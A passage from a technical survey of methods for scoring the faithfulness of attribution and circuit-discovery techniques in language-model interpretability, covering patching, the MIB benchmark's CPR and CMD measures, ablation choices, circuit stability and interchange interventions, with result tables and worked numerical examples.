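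Random rankings had recovery scores between 27.5 and 27.9 on both tasks for all six models that Jantsch and colleagues tested. This consistency probably comes from how they draw the curve: the model does nothing useful until almost every component is restored, and the last stretch then adds the same amount to the score each time. If so, about 27.5 is the effective zero of the scale, and "neurons only" did not identify important components.

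Recovery can also exceed 100%, because some components lower the probability of the right answer. If the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6, and leaving out these components raises it to 0.84, recovery is 140%. LTP's curve on IOI passed 140% and then fell as these components were restored, which lowered its average. Jantsch and colleagues blame approximation errors and LTP's focus on the answer's logit, which can cause components that suppress other names to be restored too late.

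A score above 100 therefore doesn't indicate extra faithfulness, because a subset of components that is far more confident than the model doesn't behave like the model. The score rewards separating components that support the answer from those that oppose it, which is useful but is a different property. Scores also have more room to rise when the model was unsure to begin with. A probability can't exceed 1, so recovery can reach 200% only for answers whose original probability was 0.5 or below.

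The "attention only" result on IOI is hard to interpret because that baseline may mask only heads. If so, it starts from a much less damaged model than methods that rank both heads and neurons, and its total isn't comparable with theirs. The ranking of methods in these totals also changes from model to model.

| Model | Facts: attention only | Facts: attribution patching | Facts: LTP | IOI: attention only | IOI: attribution patching | IOI: LTP |
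|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 90.24 | 120.80 | 136.45 | 90.86 | 76.30 | 127.16 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 90.84 | 107.72 | 143.76 | 94.37 | 104.50 | 172.15 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.99 | 41.98 | 104.35 | 82.45 | 32.25 | 54.91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 70.04 | 51.69 | 187.56 | 76.43 | 54.06 | 126.85 |
| GPT-2 Large | 60.44 | 230.65 | 191.11 | 75.28 | 142.03 | 112.31 |

On facts, LTP loses only on GPT-2 Large, while on IOI it leads on three of the six models. Its settings matter as much as the choice of method. On Llama-3.1-8B, the standard equal split of weight between the content and gate paths inside neurons gave an IOI total of 87.74. Putting most of the weight on the gate path raised the total to 153.37, and putting all of it on the content path cut the total to 45.04.

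### Comparing scores with exact patching

A second design avoids removing many components at once. The tester patches each component separately, records the effect, and checks whether the attribution scores agree. For a prompt $x$, a counterfactual input $x'$ and a measure of the output $\mathcal{L}$, the exact effect of component $n$ is

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - \mathcal{L}(x)$$

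where $n(x')$ is the value that the component takes on the counterfactual input. Everything upstream of the patch stays as it was, so the model is closer to its normal state than when half its neurons are at zero.

Jantsch and colleagues ran this check because they worried that zeroing had put the model off-distribution. In the comparison described earlier, on 200 IOI prompts, LTP and exact patching shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Among the causally effective heads, the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.905 and agreed on the sign of every head.

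These figures are good evidence that LTP can find most of the heads that matter for IOI and rank them in roughly the right order. They are weaker evidence that LTP rarely gives high scores to heads that don't matter. The 0.905 correlation covers only "causally effective" heads, so it would leave out a head that LTP scored highly but that had no effect when patched. Six of LTP's top 20 heads were missing from patching's top 20, and the overlap doesn't show whether they ranked just below the top 20 or far below it. The correlation also doesn't test the size of the scores, because doubling every score would leave it unchanged.

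LTP and patching can also disagree without either being wrong. LTP uses no counterfactual input, so it can give a nonzero score to a head that does the same thing on the original and counterfactual prompts, while patching gives that head an effect of zero.

### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the example of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens it has 2.7 billion neurons to patch, counting each neuron once per token. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate based on the gradient:

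$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial n}$$

The difference is how far the patch would move the component, and the gradient is how fast the output changes as the component starts to move. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component. If the replacement is zero instead of a counterfactual value, the formula becomes minus the activation times the gradient. Hong and colleagues used this version without the minus sign.

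The estimate is exact if the rest of the model responds linearly, but attention often doesn't. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and its pre-softmax score for the first is 6 higher than for the second, so it gives the first 99.8% of its attention. If a patch changes the gap from 6 to −1, the attention on the first position falls to 27%. The gradient predicts a fall of only 1.7 percentage points, about a fortieth of the real one, because the softmax is almost flat at the starting point.

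Cancellation is another source of error. If a component raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, its total effect is 0.5. If an estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, putting it at −4.95, the estimated total is 0.05, and the component drops far down the ranking.

Kramár and colleagues address both problems in a version called AtP\*. For queries and keys, they recompute the attention weights with the patched value and use the gradient only for the steps after that. For cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute estimates. In Pythia-12B, this second correction corrected the scores of three badly underestimated neurons. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation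 between direct and indirect effects can't explain its low score.

Kramár and colleagues checked the method by measuring the exact effects and then counting how many runs a user would need to find the components with the largest ones. The user patches components in the order of the estimates, so a false alarm wastes one run, while a missed component could stay hidden until very late. On Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching in random order and in blocks. AtP\* did better still on single pairs of prompts. Over many prompts, the correction for cancellation helped less, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. This check concerns only the order of the components, and they say they have no evidence on whether the estimated sizes are right.

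*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the first half of the formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from LRP. These coefficients are less erratic than gradients because they treat attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step as constants. The paper reports correlations with exact patching over 100 pairs of IOI prompts, for eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs.

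The correlation of 0.006 seems to conflict with the success that Kramár and colleagues report, and with the masking test above, where attribution patching came first on GPT-2 Large. The difference is probably due to the size of the patched parts. Kramár and colleagues patched single neurons and the queries, keys, values and outputs of single heads, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues patched the outputs of whole blocks. Kramár and colleagues expected the method to do worse on whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change and a linear approximation is less accurate. A few bad estimates can also greatly lower a correlation. The first MLP block may be one source of these, since Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that attribution patching estimates its effect poorly in GPT-2 Small.

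RelP's result holds for one task with a fixed sentence pattern. Because RelP freezes attention, it leaves out the same routing effects as DePass.

### When one component covers for another

Exact patching is a sound reference for the effect of changing one component, but a poorer guide to what that component contributes, because the rest of the model can change in response. In GPT-2 small, when researchers switched off a name mover head on the IOI task, a normally inactive backup head took over its function. *How to use and interpret activation patching* cites a study of this behaviour, called the Hydra effect, in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

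Suppose one head adds 5 to the logit of "Mary" and has such a backup, while another adds 2 and has none. Patching the first head alone lowers the logit by only 1.5, because its backup makes up the other 3.5. Patching the second alone lowers it by 2, so the smaller contributor looks more important. An attribution method that scored the heads 5 and 2 would be rated less faithful for disagreeing with these exact patching effects, although its scores correctly give each head's contribution in the unpatched run. Kramár and colleagues accept this limitation of using the exact effects as their reference.

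The direction of the patch also matters. A tester can break a working run by inserting values from the counterfactual input, or repair a counterfactual run by inserting values from the working one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* compares the two directions using two components, A and B, that feed a third.

| How A and B work | Breaking one at a time | Repairing one at a time |
|---|---|---|
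| Both are necessary | Finds both | Finds neither |
| Either is enough | Finds neither | Finds both |

An invented model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" illustrates the first row. An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. The counterfactual prompt consists of random words. Repairing only the head does not bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Repairing only the neuron does, because its value comes from a run in which the head had copied "Nobel". Testing only by repair would therefore find the neuron but miss the head it depends on.

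Real models show such joint effects too. Zhang and Nanda restored the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, first in groups of 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers and then one layer at a time. The peak effect of restoring a group was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Either the layers partly work together, or restoring a whole group stops corrupted information from entering between them. In both cases, adding up single-layer scores would understate the group's effect.

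Masking many components at once can expose these cases, but only if the right ones are masked together. Two redundant heads that each have an exact effect of zero both rank near the bottom when components are patched one at a time. Masking the bottom k or keeping only the top k then removes both heads, and accuracy falls despite their low rank.

Patching random groups of components is another way to find backup heads. Kramár and colleagues use this method to look for components that AtP\* has missed, by comparing the average effect of groups that contain a component with that of groups that don't. Suppose two redundant heads have no effect singly but an effect of 4 together. If each component joins a group with a probability of 0.1, each head's average effect is 0.4, and at a probability of 0.5 it is 2. Kramár and colleagues count this as a bias because they want to measure the effect of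 patching a single component, but it is the effect a researcher looking for backup heads would want to detect.

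## Scoring whole circuits

Scores for single components leave out how the components work together. A circuit is a subset of components, together with the connections between them, proposed as the mechanism for a task. Researchers test a circuit by letting it run normally, replacing the values of everything outside it, and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains.

Researchers call each connection between two components an edge. An attention head in layer 10 reads the sum of what all earlier components wrote to the residual stream, and each term in that sum corresponds to one edge. Suppose heads B and C both read what an earlier head A wrote. Patching A changes the input to both, while patching the edge from A to B changes only the input to B, so researchers can test B's use of A's output separately from C's.

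### The faithfulness ratio

A circuit's score needs two reference points: the full model, and a model with nothing left intact. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, combine them in one ratio:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct on the counterfactual input. $m(N)$ is its value in the full model. $m(C)$ is its value when the circuit runs normally and every edge outside it carries its value from the counterfactual input. $m(\varnothing)$ is its value for the empty circuit, where every edge carries its value from the counterfactual input.

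Suppose the full model scores "Paris" higher than "Rome" by 6 on the France prompt, and the counterfactual input is the same prompt about Italy. The empty circuit behaves as if the prompt were about Italy, so $m(\varnothing)$ is about −6. If a circuit scores "Paris" higher by 3, then $f$ = (3 + 6)/(6 + 6) = 0.75. Dividing 3 by 6 would give 0.5, because it would leave out the circuit's effect in raising the difference from −6 to 0.

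A ratio of 1 means that the circuit and the model have the same logit difference. The ratio exceeds 1 when a circuit leaves out components that reduce this difference, just as recovery can exceed 100%. Even a ratio of exactly 1 is limited evidence, because $m$ compares only two logits. For example, a circuit could match the model's logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" and still give "the" a higher logit than either.

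### Summarising circuits of many sizes

Most methods score every edge and leave the researcher to choose how many to keep. To avoid depending on that choice, Mueller and colleagues build circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plot $f$ against size. They summarise the curve in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

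where $k$ is the proportion of edges kept. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

In practice they estimate both areas with the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the average height at two neighbouring sizes by the gap between the sizes. This invented example uses four sizes.

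| Proportion of edges kept | $f$ | Distance from 1 | Added to CPR | Added to CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | | |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.99 | 0.19 |

A CPR of 0.99 looks like a near-perfect match with the model, but the small circuits fall short and the medium ones overshoot, and the two errors cancel. CMD counts both. (It slightly overcounts here. The curve crosses 1 between the second and third sizes, and the exact area between the straight lines and 1 is 0.15.)

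Mueller and colleagues separate the two measures because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. CPR is suited to finding the components that help the model do a task, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does on the task, including the parts that push it towards the wrong answer.

Both measures give most of their weight to large circuits. The interval from 50% to 100% of the edges makes up half of the range, while the five smallest sizes, from 0.1% to 2%, together span less than 2% of it. A useless method, whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model, therefore gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75 under the trapezoidal rule. Random circuits in the benchmark score close to these values, so a CMD of 0.7 is no better than chance.

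### Counting edges, components and parts of components

Some methods select edges, others select whole components, and others select single entries of a component's output vector. To put them on one scale, Mueller and colleagues use a weighted edge count:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

The sum runs over the circuit's edges from a component $u$ to a later component $v$. $N_u$ is the set of entries in $u$'s output, which the paper calls neurons, and $N_C$ is the set of entries in the circuit. Dividing the count by the number of edges in the model gives the proportion $k$.

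Suppose a head sends its output to 20 later components. Including one of those edges adds 1 to a circuit's edge count, including the whole head adds 20, and including half of the entries in its output adds 10. This count puts methods that select whole components at a disadvantage. That is reasonable if the goal is a small set of connections, but it is weak evidence of whether those methods ranked the components correctly.

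### What the benchmark found

MIB has four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. (A separate track covers methods that locate variables in activation vectors.)

Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual input, because that input partly defines the task. If the counterfactual version of an IOI sentence replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name. Researchers can develop methods on public data, but final scores come from a private test set. Its IOI sentences use names and objects that do not appear in the public training and test data, so a method can't do well by fitting particular names.

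Attribution patching on edges (EAP) uses the same gradient estimate as attribution patching on components. EAP-IG combines EAP with Integrated Gradients, taking several steps between the original and counterfactual runs in either the inputs or the activations. The table gives some of the CMD scores, where lower is better.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Llama | Colours, Qwen | Colours, Llama | Harder ARC, Llama |
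|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – | – |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
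| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with steps in the inputs performs best on average over both measures. It clearly outperforms plain EAP on IOI in Qwen, but not on the last two tasks in the table. Information flow routes, which use vector similarity instead of intervening on the model, do worse than random edges on IOI in Llama.

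Exact edge patching, which EAP approximates, has the best score on IOI in GPT-2 (0.02) but, surprisingly, scores 0.49 on the same task in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures edges one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together, as with backup heads. The second explanation can't be complete, since EAP also scores edges one at a time and reaches 0.15.

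The benchmark favours methods that resemble its own test. All evaluations patch in values from the counterfactual inputs, and EAP did much worse when it used mean values to find its circuits, scoring 0.29 instead of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2. The benchmark also tests whole heads and MLP blocks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which used MIB to test RelP, notes that this setting is less granular than its other tests, so a good score on the benchmark doesn't guarantee a good ranking of neurons.

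### Later entries and the problem of overshoot

A competition in 2025 invited other teams to beat these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight circuit-finding methods from three teams. The strongest on CPR was an ensemble that averaged the edge scores of three EAP variants and a learned mask.

The team with the strongest result on CMD noticed that an edge's score could be positive on some samples and negative on others. They resampled the training data many times and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. They then filled part of the circuit with the highest-scoring positive edges and the rest with the edges that had the largest absolute scores.

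| Method | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen | CPR: colours, Qwen | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen | CMD: colours, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Filtering unstable edges | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The ensemble's lead is based on only these three settings, because its team submitted no others. The filtering method covered nine settings and scored 0.08 or less on CMD in eight of them, but its gains over EAP-IG were mostly about 0.01. In the ninth, the colour questions in Llama, it scored 0.45, far worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. That task has only 110 training prompts, which may have made the filter unreliable, although the method scored well on the same task in Qwen and Gemma. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner" and that the best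 method appears to depend on the metric.

The CPR and CMD columns can't describe the same circuits. If $f$ averages 1.85 over all sizes, its average distance from 1 must be at least 0.85, yet EAP-IG has a CMD of 0.03 on that task. The researchers probably chose edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. A method that does well on both measures has therefore produced a separate set of good circuits for each.

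CPR has no upper limit, so a method that leaves out opposing components well can reach very high scores. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which introduces a learned ranking method called MAttr, reports CPR scores above 8 on some tasks in an extended version of the benchmark, against about 0.26 for random circuits. A score above 8 means that, on average over all sizes, the circuits moved the logit difference more than eight times as far from the empty circuit's value as the full model does. Such circuits may help someone who wants to amplify a behaviour, but they no longer behave like the model.

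Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Slaying the Hydra*. They compared MAttr's published circuits with those of their own method, JuntaLearner, on 12 combinations of model and task from MIB. The sum of 1 − CMD over the 12 was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, so the average CMD was about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. MAttr's average is worse than that of random circuits. MAttr's developers probably chose those circuits for CPR, which would make the comparison harsh, but it still shows how much results on CPR and CMD can differ.

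Vaidyanathan and colleagues also wanted to reward methods whose small circuits already work. Their circuit recognition score averages $f$ over sizes on a logarithmic scale and caps it at 1:

$$\text{CRS} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \min\{1, f(\ell_j)\}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $\ell_j$ is a circuit size and $w_j$ is the spacing between neighbouring sizes after taking logarithms. Going from 1% to 2% of the edges now counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. In one example on subject–verb agreement, one ranking recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onward, while another recovered nothing until about 1% of the model and then overshot. CPR preferred the late ranking, 1.01 to 0.94, and so, narrowly, did CMD. CRS preferred the early one, 0.76 to 0.59. The cap has a cost, though, because a circuit with $f$ = 8 gets the same credit as one with $f$ = 1.

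### Removing the circuit

The measures so far test a circuit's sufficiency. To test its comprehensiveness, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patch the circuit and leave the rest alone, and they call the result "kill". In MIB's notation, with $N\setminus C$ for the model after the circuit's removal, it is

$$\text{kill} = \frac{m(N) - m(N\setminus C)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A kill of 1 means that patching the circuit does as much damage as patching every candidate component. But a circuit can score well simply because it contains components that many tasks use. The "net" score therefore subtracts the circuit's average kill on other tasks. If a circuit has a kill of 0.9 on IOI and an average kill of 0.3 on four other tasks, its net score is 0.6.

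They tested five tasks on each of three models, using attention heads only, and summarised each measure with CRS.

| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net | Worst net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

Exact patching and EAP-IG rank heads by signed score here. MAttr is close to the best on faithfulness but clearly behind on the other two measures. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to training, since MAttr is trained by patching everything outside the circuit and JuntaLearner by patching the circuit itself. The EAP-IG results show why the net score is useful. On Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative on three because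 its top heads tended to be the same from task to task.

JuntaLearner scores heads in sets, from large to small, so that it can capture the joint effect of a head and its backup. It barely beats exact patching of single heads on these averages, but it is faster on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took at most 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching.

The method can also hold later components at their original values, which stops backups from taking over. In GPT-2 small, patching the main name mover heads as a group had an effect of 0.14, against 0.74 for their backups. Averaging over tests that held various later components fixed reversed the order, with 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups. But holding components fixed doesn't always help. Doing so for every eligible head during training lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama.

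### How ablation choices change a published score

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is the best-known circuit in a language model, and the original study reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeats the test with small changes to the method and gets scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%.

| Choice in the original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
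|---|---|---|
| Replace whole components | Replace edges | Much higher |
| Replace with mean values | Replace with values from another prompt | Lower |
| Keep each component only at the positions the circuit names | Keep it at every position or replace it at every position | Lower |
| Average the logit differences, then divide | Divide on each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The original paper described its circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so replacing edges at those positions tests its claim most directly. This test gave a median score well over 100%, so the circuit overshoots the model. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean values, although the circuit stayed the same.

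Whether we average before or after dividing matters because some prompts have a tiny denominator. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Averaging first gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. On real prompts, the paper reports outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

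Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined such outliers on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. On one prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an $f$ within 0.27 of 1, but adding more edges moved $f$ to about 80 away from 1. Across prompts, the most extreme ratios usually occurred where the full model's effect was close to zero. The difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts, so the circuits had not failed badly there. Averaging before dividing is therefore safer, though it can hide real variation. Even without the outliers, the IOI circuit's score varied a lot between prompts, and a circuit that matches the model only on average may have errors in opposite directions that cancel out.

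Other circuits' scores are just as sensitive to the choice of replacement values. One circuit covers how Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing the whole model's values with means reduced accuracy to about 33%, which is chance. Replacing them with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport reduced it to 0%, because those values carried a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% in that test. This doesn't refute the original research, whose goal was to find where recall happens, not to isolate a complete mechanism.

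The paper argues more broadly that the choice of ablation helps define the task. In a toy model that computes the proportion of x's in a sequence, one edge carries only information about token positions, which are the same in every sequence. The correct circuit therefore includes that edge if the ablation replaces values with zeros, but not if it replaces them with values from another sequence.

### Testing circuits as hypotheses

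A faithfulness score has no built-in threshold for deciding whether a circuit passes. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) sets three strict standards for circuits and turns each into a statistical test.

- Equivalence: the circuit should do better than the full model on about half of the prompts and worse on the other half. The tolerance was 10 percentage points either way.
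- Independence: after removal of the circuit, the rest of the model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: every edge should matter more than edges known to be irrelevant. To get examples of irrelevant edges, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from them.

They applied the tests to circuits in two toy models compiled from programs, where the right circuit is known, and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences. The Greater-Than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The Docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

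| Test | Compiled models | Induction | Docstring | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small, IOI and Greater-Than, fail all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's without much effect on faithfulness.

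Failing the equivalence test can mean very little, because the test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model fails, while one that scores 5 above it on half of the prompts and 5 below it on the rest passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence, since a circuit passes whenever the data do not show a violation. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often a bad circuit would pass.

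They added two easier tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's edges. MIB's results suggest that random circuits recover almost nothing even with half of the edges, so this test is less demanding than it sounds. Removing any of the four circuits also damaged the model more than removing random edges from outside that circuit.

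But in the removal test for IOI and Greater-Than, patching only the circuit with values from another prompt unexpectedly did more damage than patching the whole model. This effect disappeared when the researchers used zeros instead. Patching the whole model may do less damage because the model then consistently processes the other prompt, whereas patching part of it mixes two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

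### Whether the same circuit comes back

Researchers usually find a circuit once, from one set of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search on resampled data and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They used EAP-IG on IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than, with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Redrawing the prompts from the same dataset gave an average index of 0.56. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

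Part of the cause is that an edge's true importance varies between prompts. When the researchers measured exact effects in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean.

Changing the method's settings had an even greater effect. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one variant's circuit had an index of only 0.07 with the median circuit. But both circuits were very small, with nine edges in the variant's and six in the median, so an index of 0.07 means that they shared one edge. The circuits also gave a different output from the full model on 69% of prompts. Methods can be expected to disagree about circuits that reproduce the model so poorly, and larger, more faithful circuits might overlap more.

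Better scoring removes some of the instability. EAP-IG multiplies a component's total change by its average gradient. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the change that took place at that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

where $a$ is an activation on the edge, $M$ is the output measure, and $x^0$ to $x^K$ are evenly spaced inputs between the counterfactual and the original. Suppose an activation rises by 2 in the first of two steps and then stays still, while the gradient is 3 at the first step and 0 at the second. The new score is 3 × 2 = 6, which is the real effect if the gradient stays at 3 throughout the first step. EAP-IG gives 2 × 1.5 = 3. In their experiments, the new score produced circuits that overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more when they redrew the prompts.

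A stricter approach is to keep only the parts that nearly every search selects. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does this for image classifiers and reports an average overlap of 0.973 between runs with different random seeds. This doesn't show that circuits in language models would be equally stable.

Wu and colleagues think rewording a prompt is a deeper problem. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small, and the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. Méloux and colleagues found much less sensitivity to paraphrasing, with an average index of 0.80. But they did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, and they averaged scores over many prompts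 before choosing edges, which would hide differences between templates.

Low overlap between circuits doesn't prove that the model uses different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. A sequence such as "A B C D" appears earlier in the prompt, and the model must complete "A B C" with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different edges, but edges specific to one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most groups alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

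Redundancy could explain this. If two routes through the model carry the same information, a search that removes unnecessary edges can drop either one, and a slight difference in the data may decide which. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests correctly detected different circuits for the two rules, but they could still have missed very small differences in the copying task.

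This weakens Wu and colleagues' argument from overlap. But they also report a case where they patched a circuit found on one prompt, trying to encourage plural verbs on another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead. Trying each circuit on the other templates would test their conclusion more directly than counting shared edges.

Such tests must restrict the model to exactly the circuit's edges. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. For the copying task, this looser method raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It also made the circuits look more alike in function than the selected edges justified, because most of the performance could come from edges that the search had discarded.

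## Testing subspaces by swapping values between inputs

A circuit identifies the components that a task depends on, but not the information they carry. A more specific claim is that one subspace of the activations carries a particular piece of information, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. To test this claim, researchers write a small algorithm that has the position as a variable. They change the variable in the algorithm and the subspace's value in the model, then check whether the two outputs match.

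The new value comes from a counterfactual input, so the swap is a form of activation patching. Researchers call it an interchange intervention when they use it to test whether part of a model plays the role of a variable in an algorithm.

### Swapping the carry in a sum

MIB, the benchmark used for many of the circuit results, has a separate track for testing these claims. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with two-digit addition. Their algorithm adds the units digits, sets a carry variable to 1 if the sum is at least 10 and to 0 otherwise, and then adds the carry to the tens digits. Suppose the claim is that a certain subspace holds the carry. The base input is 17+25 and the counterfactual input is 30+47.

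1. Run the algorithm on 30+47. The units digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0.
2. Run the algorithm on 17+25 with the carry fixed at 0. The units digit of the answer is still 2, but the tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The algorithm therefore predicts 32 instead of 42.
3. Run the model on 30+47 and record the subspace's value.
4. Run the model on 17+25, replace only the subspace with the recorded value, and read the answer.

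An answer of 32 supports the claim. If the model still answers 42, the swap had no effect on the output. An answer of 77 would suggest that the subspace carries the other prompt's whole answer, and 72 would suggest that it carries its tens digit.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree after the swap:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in\mathcal D}\mathbf 1\big[\mathcal N_{\Pi\leftarrow c}(b)=\mathcal H_{X\leftarrow c}(b)\big]$$

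Here $\mathcal D$ is the set of pairs, each with a base input $b$ and a counterfactual input $c$. $\mathcal H_{X\leftarrow c}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on $b$ when the variable $X$ is set to the value it takes on $c$, and $\mathcal N_{\Pi\leftarrow c}(b)$ is the model's output on $b$ when the subspace $\Pi$ is set to the value it takes on $c$. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. MIB leaves out pairs in which the model gets either prompt wrong, so its scores apply only to how the model produces correct answers.

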